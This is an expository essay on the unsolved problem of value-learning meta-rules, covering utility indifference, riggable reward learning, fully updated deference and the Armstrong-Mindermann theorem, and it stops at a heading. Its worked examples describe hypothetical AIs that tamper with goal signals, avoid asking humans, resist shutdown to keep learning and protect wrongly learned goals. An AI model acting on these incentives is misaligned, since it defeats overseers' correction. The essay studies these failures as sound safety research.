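# The Arbital claim that meta-rules for value learning are still unsolved

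## What the Arbital page claims and why signals from humans are not enough

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn its goals from data about people, so that programmers do not have to write them out. Any such system needs a rule that turns the data into a goal. In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) claimed that nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory rule, whether for everything that humans value or for a single limited job. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The page went up on 21 February 2017, and Yudkowsky revised it the next day. It is a few hundred words long and contains no theorem.

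Yudkowsky's page was first published on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment that its makers envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017 and the site slowly broke down. According to the announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to the wiki on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. Yudkowsky's page is now there.

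### A complicated goal can come from a short rule

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as it can. Programmers could in principle write one directly, listing everything that makes an outcome good. This would be an object-level goal, and Arbital's *Complexity of value* claims that any adequate one would be very long. Length here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Most strings can't be compressed much, and any given compression scheme can shorten fewer than one in a thousand by more than ten bits.

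The argument that human values are incompressible starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, among them pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Attempts to reduce the list to one entry tend to fail once an optimiser is powerful enough. A weak happiness-maximiser might give people a little more freedom because that makes them a little happier, but a strong one would do better by building a great many brains and setting each to maximum happiness. Value may also be fragile, so that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition could produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. Arbital offers no "central demonstration" that every simple formula must fail, only a strong prior expectation that they will.

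The thesis covers an AI that gets no further data from people once its programmers have finished it. Let the AI look at people and the accounting changes. If a rule *M* takes data *D* as input and returns the goal *V*, then

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(D) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. A complex goal forces the right-hand side to be large, but the data can carry nearly all of the load. "Copy this disk" is a short instruction whatever the disk holds. Human brains must already contain whatever complexity human values have, Yudkowsky argues, since people cannot even talk about a thing that nothing in their brains points to. So a rule that reads the goal off those brains, or off a full description of a world with the brains in it, might be short.

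Such a rule is a meta-rule. In the comments under the complexity page, a reader asked what a "meta solution" was. Yudkowsky replied that it was anything that adds "a level of indirection" rather than giving programmers one true goal to hard-code. His examples included an AI that models human minds and desires, and an AI that learns from labelled data and asks about ambiguous cases. He also named coherent extrapolated volition, roughly the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

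### What would make the claim true

The page defines the claim as true if nobody has yet proposed a "satisfactory fixed/simple algorithm" whose input is "a material description of the universe, and/or channels of sensory observation" and whose output is "ideal values or a task identification". The claim is about the state of the field at a given date, so it can be true even if a good proposal is possible, until someone makes one. Yudkowsky writes in a summary missing from the LessWrong copy that a simple meta-level program could exist in principle, though there are "arguably fundamental reasons" why finding one is hard. A weakness in the claim's wording is that the page does not define "satisfactory".

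The output clause covers two problems. In the ambitious form, the rule has to return humans' ideal values. In the narrow form, it has to identify one intended, limited task. Yudkowsky's example is to develop molecular nanotechnology, use it to make a single strawberry, and then stop, with as few side effects as possible. The input in the narrow form is whatever an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could reasonably observe while cooperating with its programmers, or a model of humans that it could reasonably build. People who favour limited tasks hope that such tasks are safer because, as Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* explains, users can answer the system's questions before and during the job, and the job ends within a limited space and time. A good proposal for either form would refute the claim, so the narrow form is the more natural place to look for a counterexample.

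"Narrow value learning" also has other meanings. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses it to mean learning the subgoals and instrumental values a person is already pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday and not inconveniencing anyone. *What is narrow value learning?* uses it to mean producing wanted behaviour in some narrow domain, with imitation of humans as the simplest case. Success at either would not automatically be evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, because no human knows how to build a strawberry out of molecules, so an AI would have nobody to imitate.

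Yudkowsky also limits the claim in two ways. First, he writes that there is "no strong reason to think" that the rule in the narrow form is highly complex in an absolute sense. The complexity thesis therefore doesn't support the narrow claim, which rests on the lack of proposals and the specific obstacles below. Second, a footnote exempts an approach he calls "rather non-meta". Programmers could wait until the AI's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, is rich enough to describe the outcome they want, then inspect it and write the preferences in by hand.

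### An AI that chooses its own signal

The simplest meta-rule is to let people tell the AI which goal to pursue. Suppose the AI maximises U1 if a future signal reads 1, and U2 if it reads 2. Yudkowsky points out that the AI then has an incentive to tamper with the signal so that it shows whichever number corresponds to the easier goal.

Some invented numbers give a sense of how strong the incentive can be. Let the best reachable value be 100 under U1 and 40 under U2. Let the humans send 2 with probability 0.9 if nothing interferes, and let tampering cost 5. An AI that leaves the signal alone expects

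0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46,

while one that forces the signal to read 1 gets 100 − 5 = 95. The humans very probably wanted U2, and this fact enters the AI's calculation only as a reason to tamper.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a more everyday example. A robot at the door of a concert is supposed to give wristbands to visitors over 18. Later it serves at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband. It loses a point whenever a human check finds a wrongly assigned band, but humans check only one visitor in a hundred. A visitor who looks under age is under age with probability 2/3, so the expected penalty for giving that visitor a band is 1/150 of a point. Since the band also brings in almost a whole point at the bar, the robot gives everybody one.

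The AI does not need to touch any hardware either. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that is evenly split on whether cakes or deaths are good. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it predicts that people will answer "cake" if it asks them. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly split and cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It chooses not to ask because that option has the higher value.

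### Paying the AI to be indifferent

Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had been working on a fix for some years. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010) uses the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI has strong reason to get control of the detonator, but it would have no such reason if it scored detonation and non-detonation equally.

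The 2015 paper extends the idea to changes of goal. When a signal moves the AI from utility function u to utility function v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

The middle term subtracts what the AI expects to gain under the new goal, and the last term adds what it would have expected under the old one. In the running example, a signal of 2 now gives 40 − 40 + 100 = 100, the same as a signal of 1. Leaving the signal alone is worth 100 and tampering is worth 95, so the AI no longer has an incentive to tamper.

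An AI with no reason to interfere with the signal also has no reason to preserve it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky and Armstrong co-authored, proved this for a close variant of the formula. Suppose an action gains 1 extra point under U1 but destroys the AI's ability to pursue U2. The best value under U2 drops from 40 to 0, the deduction drops with it, and the compensation rises to 101. The AI takes the action, and would do so however large the loss under U2. Likewise, when it builds other machines, it will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make them respond to the signal.

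They also found that the AI behaves as if the signal to switch will never come, which leads to odd gambles. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI on heads and nothing on tails, and pressing a button shuts the AI down. Watching the coin is worth 5, but building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. An AI like this could arrange its own shutdown in all but the luckiest outcomes, or do damage so that people press the button for it.

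Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might stop the AI from gambling, but they were less hopeful about the neglected switch. By their account, Armstrong's version avoids neglect of the switch but still makes the AI take bad gambles. Armstrong nevertheless lists such neglect as a possible drawback and suggests that a small tweak might fix it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies an AI that learns its reward from a human, contains a similar result: a naive version of indifference need not stop the AI from avoiding states in which a person could press the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* classes the switching problem as open and as the simplest case of learning a goal from observation.

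Indifference concerns how an AI moves from one goal to another, but it doesn't specify what the new goal, v, should be. Armstrong calls getting the agent to converge on human-friendly values the "much bigger" part of the challenge, so even a flawless version of indifference would not have been the meta-rule that Yudkowsky said was missing.

### Treating the signal as evidence

A different repair treats the signal as evidence about which goal is correct, whereas in the tampering example the signal makes a goal correct. The correct goal is now a fact settled before the AI does anything. With the same numbers, and assuming that the best outcome under either goal is worthless under the other, waiting for an honest signal is still worth 46 because the signal reveals the correct goal. An AI that forges the signal loses 5, learns nothing, and has to act on the original odds of nine to one. Its best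 option is then to pursue U2, which is worth 0.9 × 40 − 5 = 31, so tampering is a mistake by the AI's own standard.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made this precise, using reward functions instead of utility functions. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to aim for. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. If the mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask, which makes the learning process *riggable*. Such a learner can waste value. If asking the mother loses it 1 point, whichever career it ends up with, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

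A process is *unriggable* if no policy of the agent changes the reward function that it expects to end up with. That turns out to be too weak. Imagine a chess program whose side depends on a coin toss, and which can reverse its goal beforehand, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance of ending up with either reward function stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. The program reverses its goal all the same, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The stronger property is to be *uninfluenceable*, which means that the environment alone fixes the probability of each reward function and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment:

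P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history).

The child's process has this property if the parents are sure to agree, since asking either one then reveals which world the child is in.

A designer can give any learning process the property with a counterfactual trick, which is to tell the AI to maximise the reward function that somebody *would have* written in an envelope in an hour's time had nobody switched the AI on. The AI can still forge a note, but the forgery is no evidence of what that person would have written. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents. The correct standard was stipulated to be the mother's answer. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided them and went for the money. It credited itself with 4.9 points but scored −0.1 by the correct standard, while the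 counterfactual learner fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. In a real case, somebody would have to supply that stipulation, which is the meta-rule.

The paper acknowledges that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, it will "almost certainly be riggable". To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers would therefore have to settle a great deal beforehand. They would also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms that the AI can use.

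### When the AI has nothing left to learn

An AI that knows it may have the wrong goal might let people correct it because it believes they know something it does not. This uncertainty seemed to reduce how much had to be settled, but Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the approach stops working.

Suppose the AI has narrowed the candidates to U2 and U3, which are equally likely and hard to satisfy together. A compromise between them would score 50. Humans pursuing what they want would score 60 under whichever candidate is right. If those are the only options, the AI lets the humans switch it off. But it could also avoid the switch, study the humans until it knows which candidate is right, and then optimise that one for a score of 100. If it expects to learn more, it therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now.

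One attempted fix is to make the right answer impossible to observe. This undercuts the AI's reason for deferring to humans, which was that their behaviour tracks the right answer. An AI that can learn nothing further also maximises the weighted average of the remaining candidates, as if that average had always been its fixed goal.

How much damage this does depends on the goal the AI ends up with. If its meta-rule leads to what humans really value, nobody needs it to defer once it has finished learning, as the Arbital page allows. If the rule is wrong, the AI learns a wrong goal and has a reason to protect it, so it will resist changes to the rule as it would resist changes to the goal. Soares and colleagues give the case of an AI told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to correct it by voicing their dissatisfaction. The AI will learn whether opiates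 or stimulants work better, but it will not let anyone stop it from drugging people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which presents the argument as MIRI's reply to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, gives a similar example of an AI that is unsure of humanity's favourite colour but certain that it should make paperclips in that colour.

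The argument's conclusion is that uncertainty cannot replace a correct meta-rule. It does not show that learning from humans must fail. According to the Arbital page, every formal meta-rule proposed by 2017 had failed immediately.

### Human error and changing ontologies

Even a signal that nothing can tamper with comes from people who make mistakes, especially about complicated questions. Yudkowsky gives the example of a scheme in which humans press a button if something goes wrong. Some plans go wrong in ways that nobody notices until it is too late, so nobody presses the button and the AI treats this as approval. If a rule defines the goal by the signal, every such mistake becomes a goal. Treating the signal as evidence instead requires a model of when people err, which is hard to build because behaviour alone does not separate a person's errors from their preferences, as Armstrong and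 Sören Mindermann later proved.

The last obstacle, specifying what a goal refers to, would remain even if people never erred. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has suggested a realistic way to identify "any kind of goal whatsoever" in an ontology flexible enough to describe the material universe. Another page in the wiki, *ontology identification*, simplifies the problem to an AI that should make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics might write a utility function that counts basic objects of the type "carbon atom". When the AI discovers protons, the best account of the world no longer has basic objects of that type in it.

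A person would simply say that a carbon atom is one whose nucleus has six protons. No one had a formula, or even a candidate for one, for making an AI's utility function carry over in this way. An AI that could only consider atomic hypotheses would conclude that its universe was a simulation running on a huge computer made of classical atoms, and would try to maximise the diamond outside the simulation. The same kind of problem would arise without new physics if the AI found a more efficient way to represent diamonds internally, which would probably happen far sooner.

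An AI that is unsure could ask its programmers, but then it needs a concept of "programmer" that still works after the same shift in its ontology. Such shifts also affect the hand-written goals that Yudkowsky's footnote exempts, since the programmers might have to inspect the ontology again each time it changed.

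## Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Even if nobody can tamper with the signal, and an AI can already predict what a person would do in every situation, the AI still has to work out what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot do this without further assumptions about how the person turns wants into actions. The paper first appeared in December 2017, ten months after the Arbital page, and then in 2018 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

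The result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Researchers already knew of two reasons why several reward functions might fit the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. The agent may also have acted in too few environments, which more observation can fix. Armstrong and Mindermann added a third reason, which is that the agent may be irrational, and this creates an ambiguity that remains however much behaviour is observed.

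### One behaviour, several preferences

In the formal setting, a person moves between states and picks an action in each. A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A policy π lists the person's action in every state. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if

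p(R) = π.

The AI knows π and the environment perfectly and has to find R. Asking the person questions gives it no new information, because answering is an action and π already specifies how the person would answer.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line and uses a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and connect the result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra assumptions.

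Their main example of a bias is anchoring. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. In an invented version, a buyer bids £3 for a chocolate bar after seeing a low number and £5 for the same bar after seeing a high one, in an auction where the best bid is whatever the bar is worth to the buyer. Most people would say the bar is worth about £4 and the number shifts the bid by £1. Other readings fit the bids equally well, and an AI bidding on the buyer's behalf would act differently under each.

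| Reading | Planner | Reward function | The AI's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Finds the best bid, then moves it £1 down after a low number and £1 up after a high one | Highest for a bid of £4 | £4 |
| Fully rational | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the bid the buyer actually makes, 0 for any other | £3 after a low number, £5 after a high one |
| Indifferent | Returns the buyer's actual bids whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Any bid |
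| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the bid the buyer actually makes, 0 for any other | Any bid except the buyer's own |
| Biased, with both signs reversed | Reverses the sign of the reward, then works as in the first row | Lowest for a bid of £4 | As far from £4 as the rules allow |

Armstrong and Mindermann can build the rational, indifferent and anti-rational pairs from any policy, and they call all three degenerate. The last row is the negated pair (−p, −R), where the planner −p does with R what p would do with −R. This pair fits the policy π because the two reversals cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

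To say how much harm the wrong reading could do, they borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted reward. The regret of a policy is the gap between the best achievable score and the score the policy gets. If the AI follows policy a, and b ranges over all policies, then

max over R of Reg(a, R) ≥ ½ × max over R and b of Reg(b, R).

So whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one. By Theorem 1, that reward function fits the observed behaviour. Suppose the best policy scores 1 under R, the worst scores 0, and the AI's policy scores 0.7. Its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is 0.3. Under −R the best possible score is 0 and the AI gets −0.7, so its regret is 0.7. The two regrets add up to 1 for any policy, so one of them must be at least 0.5. This bound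 covers only the worst case, and how likely that case is depends on the AI's prior.

### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Theorems of this kind usually no longer apply once a learner favours simple hypotheses. The standard method halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. The paper's surprising result is that this may not work for inferring preferences from behaviour.

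Given the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a short program can apply its planner to its reward function to get π. Another short program can turn π into the planner that always returns π and attach a reward of zero. This indifferent pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, and similar constructions work for the other two degenerate pairs. By Proposition 7, the complexity of all three is within a constant c of the minimum. By Proposition 8, the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) are within c of each other.

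Both propositions hold relative to a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these constructions add at most c bits. Some condition like this is necessary because anyone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair. Defining a reasonable language is an old open problem, but ordinary languages seem to qualify because finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

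Other measures of simplicity also fail to exclude the degenerate pairs. Counting running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours that same pair, and limiting only the planner's favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but one could then divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

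Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9). They support this with informal arguments. The intended pair has to include the size of every bias and the reason that anchoring, for example, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on who is judging. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and even the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to read preferences off behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this failure as indicative, not as proof.

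### Could the intended pair be the simplest after all?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, accepted the constructions but thought the arguments for Conjecture 9 failed. He called the opposing view the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. On this view, no program for a person's behaviour is shorter than one that applies the intended planner p to the intended reward function R. If so, a degenerate pair built from π has to include p and R plus a little more. Human preferences can be arbitrarily complex, provided that no shorter program produces the same behaviour.

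The chocolate example can show how this might happen if the buyer bids on 100 goods, once after a low number and once after a high one. A plain list of the bids takes 200 numbers. If the anchor always shifts a bid up or down by £1, then 100 values and one shift reproduce the whole list, so the biased reading does compress the behaviour. But "each good is worth the lower bid, and a high number adds £2" also takes 101 numbers, and on that reading the chocolate is worth £3. Most of the saving also disappears if the shift varies from one good to the next.

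Kokotajlo also thought that the argument proved too much, because the same reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. One could instead posit a void and a law that E then happens, or make E the initial condition and have the law do nothing. These explanations are barely more complex than the simplest one, and physicists haven't finished searching for the laws either, but few people conclude that Occam's razor cannot find them.

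Armstrong replied in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that rival explanations matter more for preferences than for physics. He imagines invisible angels that push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the relative probability of the two theories, but a physicist can make the same predictions with either. The readings of the buyer also predict identical bids, but an AI would act very differently depending on which one it used. Kokotajlo pointed out that physics has uses beyond prediction, such as working out what would have happened if somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. A physicist whose only law is "E happens" would have to answer that nothing would have changed. This makes physics and preferences more alike, but it gives no reason to think that Occam's razor finds the right preferences.

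Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made what seems to be the stronger objection in the comments. There may be a simple law of physics that holds whatever the initial conditions are, but Shah would be astonished if humans had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. If N decompositions are about equally complex, the chance that the intended one is also the simplest is roughly 1/N. Kokotajlo replied that the razor picks the simplest candidate, not a random one. That is true, but his reply needs a reason to expect the simplest candidate to be the intended one, and there is none in the example with 100 goods. Kokotajlo himself suspected that his hypothesis was false. He expected the simplest account of a human mind to have many components, which would leave people to argue about which of them an AI should be faithful to.

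Armstrong defends the conjecture mainly by appealing to what he calls the bias function, which records how far a person falls short in each state. Under the intended reading the buyer falls short by £1 every time, while under the rational and indifferent readings the error is always zero. A program for the intended pair therefore has to supply both the behaviour and a detailed map of errors. Armstrong compares it to a compressed file that holds two pictures, which will be larger than a file that holds only the first unless the second is easy to derive from it. Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question, because if the shortest program for the behaviour already computes p and R, the map of errors needs no extra information. Armstrong allowed that this was possible, but took the fact that nobody had found such a derivation as evidence against it. They disagree about how many bits it takes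 to get from a full description of behaviour to the intended pair, which nobody has measured.

Armstrong and Kokotajlo also disagreed about the negated pair. Armstrong held that Occam's razor cannot be used to distinguish the intended pair from its negative. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog version of the theorem, he says the two differ by only "two minus signs". Kokotajlo answered that one can reverse the parts of any theory so that the changes cancel, and that if this mattered, the razor would be useless everywhere.

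Suppose the double negation costs ten bits. The negated pair then gets 1/1,024 of the intended pair's weight. An AI that averaged over the two would maximise

(1,024/1,025) × R − (1/1,025) × R ≈ 0.998 × R,

and would choose exactly as if it were certain of R. So Armstrong's claim is stronger than Proposition 8, which limits the difference in length but does not show that it is zero. On the other hand, nothing guarantees that the intended pair is the shorter one. "Minimise" is as easy to write as "maximise", and a table of penalties takes up as much room as a table of rewards. If the two descriptions are equally long, the rewards cancel out and the AI is indifferent. If the negated one is shorter, the AI pursues the opposite of what people want.

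This exchange does not affect Theorem 1, the regret bound, or Propositions 7 and 8 for the languages they cover. Conjecture 9 is still unproven, and without it the paper shows only that a simplicity prior is not guaranteed to find the right preferences, not that it will find the wrong ones. An AI that settled on the wrong pair could not discover this by watching people, because the wrong pair predicts everything they do.

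### Learning the biases, and getting them slightly wrong

One response is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents in a small grid. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. To get around the theorem, the researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption does not distinguish an agent maximising R from one minimising −R, so they also assumed either that the agent was close to optimal or that the learner knew the true rewards in some tasks. Learning the biases could beat assuming the wrong ones, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network.

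Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, have since dealt with much of the practical difficulty. They skip the planner and train a network on paired examples to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Their method scores close to the ceiling on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. On robotics tasks it infers rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allow, however bad those are. The method needs the same kind of behaviour in use as in training, and somebody must supply the true rewards for the training examples. An experimenter who has set the robot's task can do this easily, but for human values, whoever labels the examples must already have decided which actions are mistakes.

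Most methods instead fix a planner in advance, which works only if that planner is close enough to the person's real one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how close it has to be. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can tolerate no error in that assumption. The Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better actions with higher probability, tolerates some error. It still recovers the right optimal policies if the person has some chance of taking each action and takes the best ones most often. The buyer doesn't meet even this condition, since £4 is the best bid and the buyer never makes it.

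None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the rate at which a person values later rewards less. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where they are opposites. It finds that the distance can reach 0.5 however small the error in the discount rate. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that a small error would do little damage.

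The cause is a term that one can add to the reward without changing behaviour. If the discount rate is γ, then for any function Φ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ does not change what the agent does, because the additions cancel over time. But if the true rate is γ + 0.001, a thousandth of Φ(s′) is left over at every step, and since Φ can be in the millions, this can outweigh the real reward. A mistaken model of how actions change the environment is equally dangerous, but a wrong guess about how noisy the person's choices are does no harm. These are worst cases, and a narrower set of candidate rewards might avoid some of them.

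Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity and error "except possibly in very narrow domains". The exception might help with some limited tasks, but Yudkowsky's strawberry task has no human demonstrator.

Recent papers support this result, though one is more encouraging. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that even a correct model of the human leaves a term like Φ undetermined, however rich the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that under a wrong model the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own, so a clear answer is not evidence that the model was right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert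 whose behaviour fits a reward near the true one. The expert's shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch between the two rewards, and the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does. But an AI cannot confirm from behaviour alone that the true reward is nearby.

### What the result rules out

People routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Any meta-rule that infers preferences from behaviour must contain some normative assumptions.

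The assumptions can be short. In the chocolate example, assuming that the buyer does better than chance at getting what they want rules out the indifferent reading and both readings with reversed signs. Assuming that an irrelevant number does not change what a good is worth also rules out the fully rational reading. A third assumption, that errors in the two directions are equally large, gives a value of £4 instead of £3 or £5. This third assumption would be false for somebody who habitually overbids, and nobody could tell this from any record of the bids.

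Programmers can add such assumptions without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a team that trains a network to filter out clickbait, which is roughly what people click on but would not ultimately want to see. The team picks the first examples, labels the doubtful ones and corrects what look like bugs, relying at each step on its own view of what readers want.

The theorem covers only behaviour, but Yudkowsky's claim also allows a meta-rule to use a full description of the world, including people's brains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want money and think her cards are good enough to win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her algorithm would show whether she was estimating from the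 cards or from Bob's manner. Inspecting the algorithm works only if the variable labelled as a card estimate really is one, and the variables in a brain are not labelled. A meta-rule that uses information about brains has more evidence, but it still needs an assumption about which parts count as preferences. Several written proposals include such an assumption.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to change Yudkowsky's "unsolved" to "unsolvable". Armstrong suspects that a few assumptions will be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists expect. His view is compatible with Conjecture 9. If the necessary assumptions took 1,000 bits to write down, they would add only 125 bytes to a program, but under a simplicity prior they could make the intended pair about 2^1000 times less likely than a degenerate one. So a short meta-rule could exist even if a search for the simplest explanation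 of human behaviour would never find it.

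## Written rules proposed for reading values off a model of the world

Yudkowsky also wrote that no pseudocode solves any variant of the problem "even in principle". This makes his claim stronger, because even a rule that only an unlimited computer could run would count against it. One such rule was already in print when he wrote this, and several people have since published more detailed ones.

### Oesterheld's sum over all structures

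In *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, Oesterheld (2015) tried to state preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, in terms of physics alone. Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each hold one of a few values and change by a fixed rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. Economists who formalise utilitarianism start from a list of agents and their utility functions, but the cells carry no labels, so Oesterheld needs a rule for finding both the agents and their preferences.

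Oesterheld calls any finite group of cells at one moment a structure. To find out what a structure wants, he treats each utility function u as a hypothesis about why somebody might have put the structure there, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

The prior P(u) favours utility functions with short descriptions. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure. This probability is high if the structure is good at raising u and few other structures are as good. For example, entropy increases almost regardless of which structure is present, so an organism that increases entropy probably doesn't want to. The structure's welfare is the average of all utility functions weighted by these probabilities, and the value of a whole history is the sum of welfare over every structure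 at every time step.

On paper, Oesterheld's formula fits Yudkowsky's definition of the ambitious form. It is short, takes a material description of the universe as input, and outputs a number for every possible history. The sum also includes rocks and puddles, but Oesterheld expects most of their weight to fall on constant utility functions, which don't affect any choice. His normative assumptions are that structures are roughly rational and that their welfare adds up.

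He calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and keeps them as parameters, so he has written a family of rules rather than a single one. He does not settle which theory of rational choice the imagined agent follows. He also sets aside how to compare utilities between individuals, even though u and 2u express the same preferences but 2u counts for twice as much in the sum. The sum can be infinite or depend on the order of its terms. It also seems to count each person many times, since a person next to ten cells of air belongs to 2^10 = 1,024 structures that differ only in how much of the air they include.

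### A program for an unlimited computer

June Ku wrote MetaEthical.AI (2019) in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, rather than in pseudocode. The program takes a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, and outputs a utility function for an AI.

The program first looks for the decision algorithm that each brain implements, described in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of neurons. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure, compress its behaviour well, and describe the person charitably, as coherent and good at pursuing goals. The program then works out what the person's thoughts refer to, starting with sense data and building up through logical and causal combinations. Finally, it considers many ways the person might develop. It gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding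 what to value, provided they don't involve too much unrelated change.

Ku's program looks inside the brain, so it has evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem excludes. A planner that ignores its reward function would be a poor match for a brain that compares outcomes. But a planner and reward with both signs reversed might match as well as the intended pair, so the program needs charity to rule out the reversed pair. Charity is therefore a normative assumption, and so is the decision to trust people's own higher standards.

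Ku said that about 42 per cent of the procedures had an automated test, generally the easier ones. Ku expected many more bugs, mostly minor, and noted that code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. One reader suspected that some functions do things nobody knows how to do, such as mapping a brain to the values of its "rational self". Ku asked for a specific example and said that the only uncomputable part was Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace. Another reader thought the program might be useful as an ideal, like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can run.

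A rule that only has to work in principle can be impractical, but its output still has to be right. Ku's program has to trade compression against charity, and if it gets that trade-off wrong, it could run perfectly and still return the wrong values. Automated tests can show that the code does what Ku intended, but not that the result matches what people value.

### Finding the user

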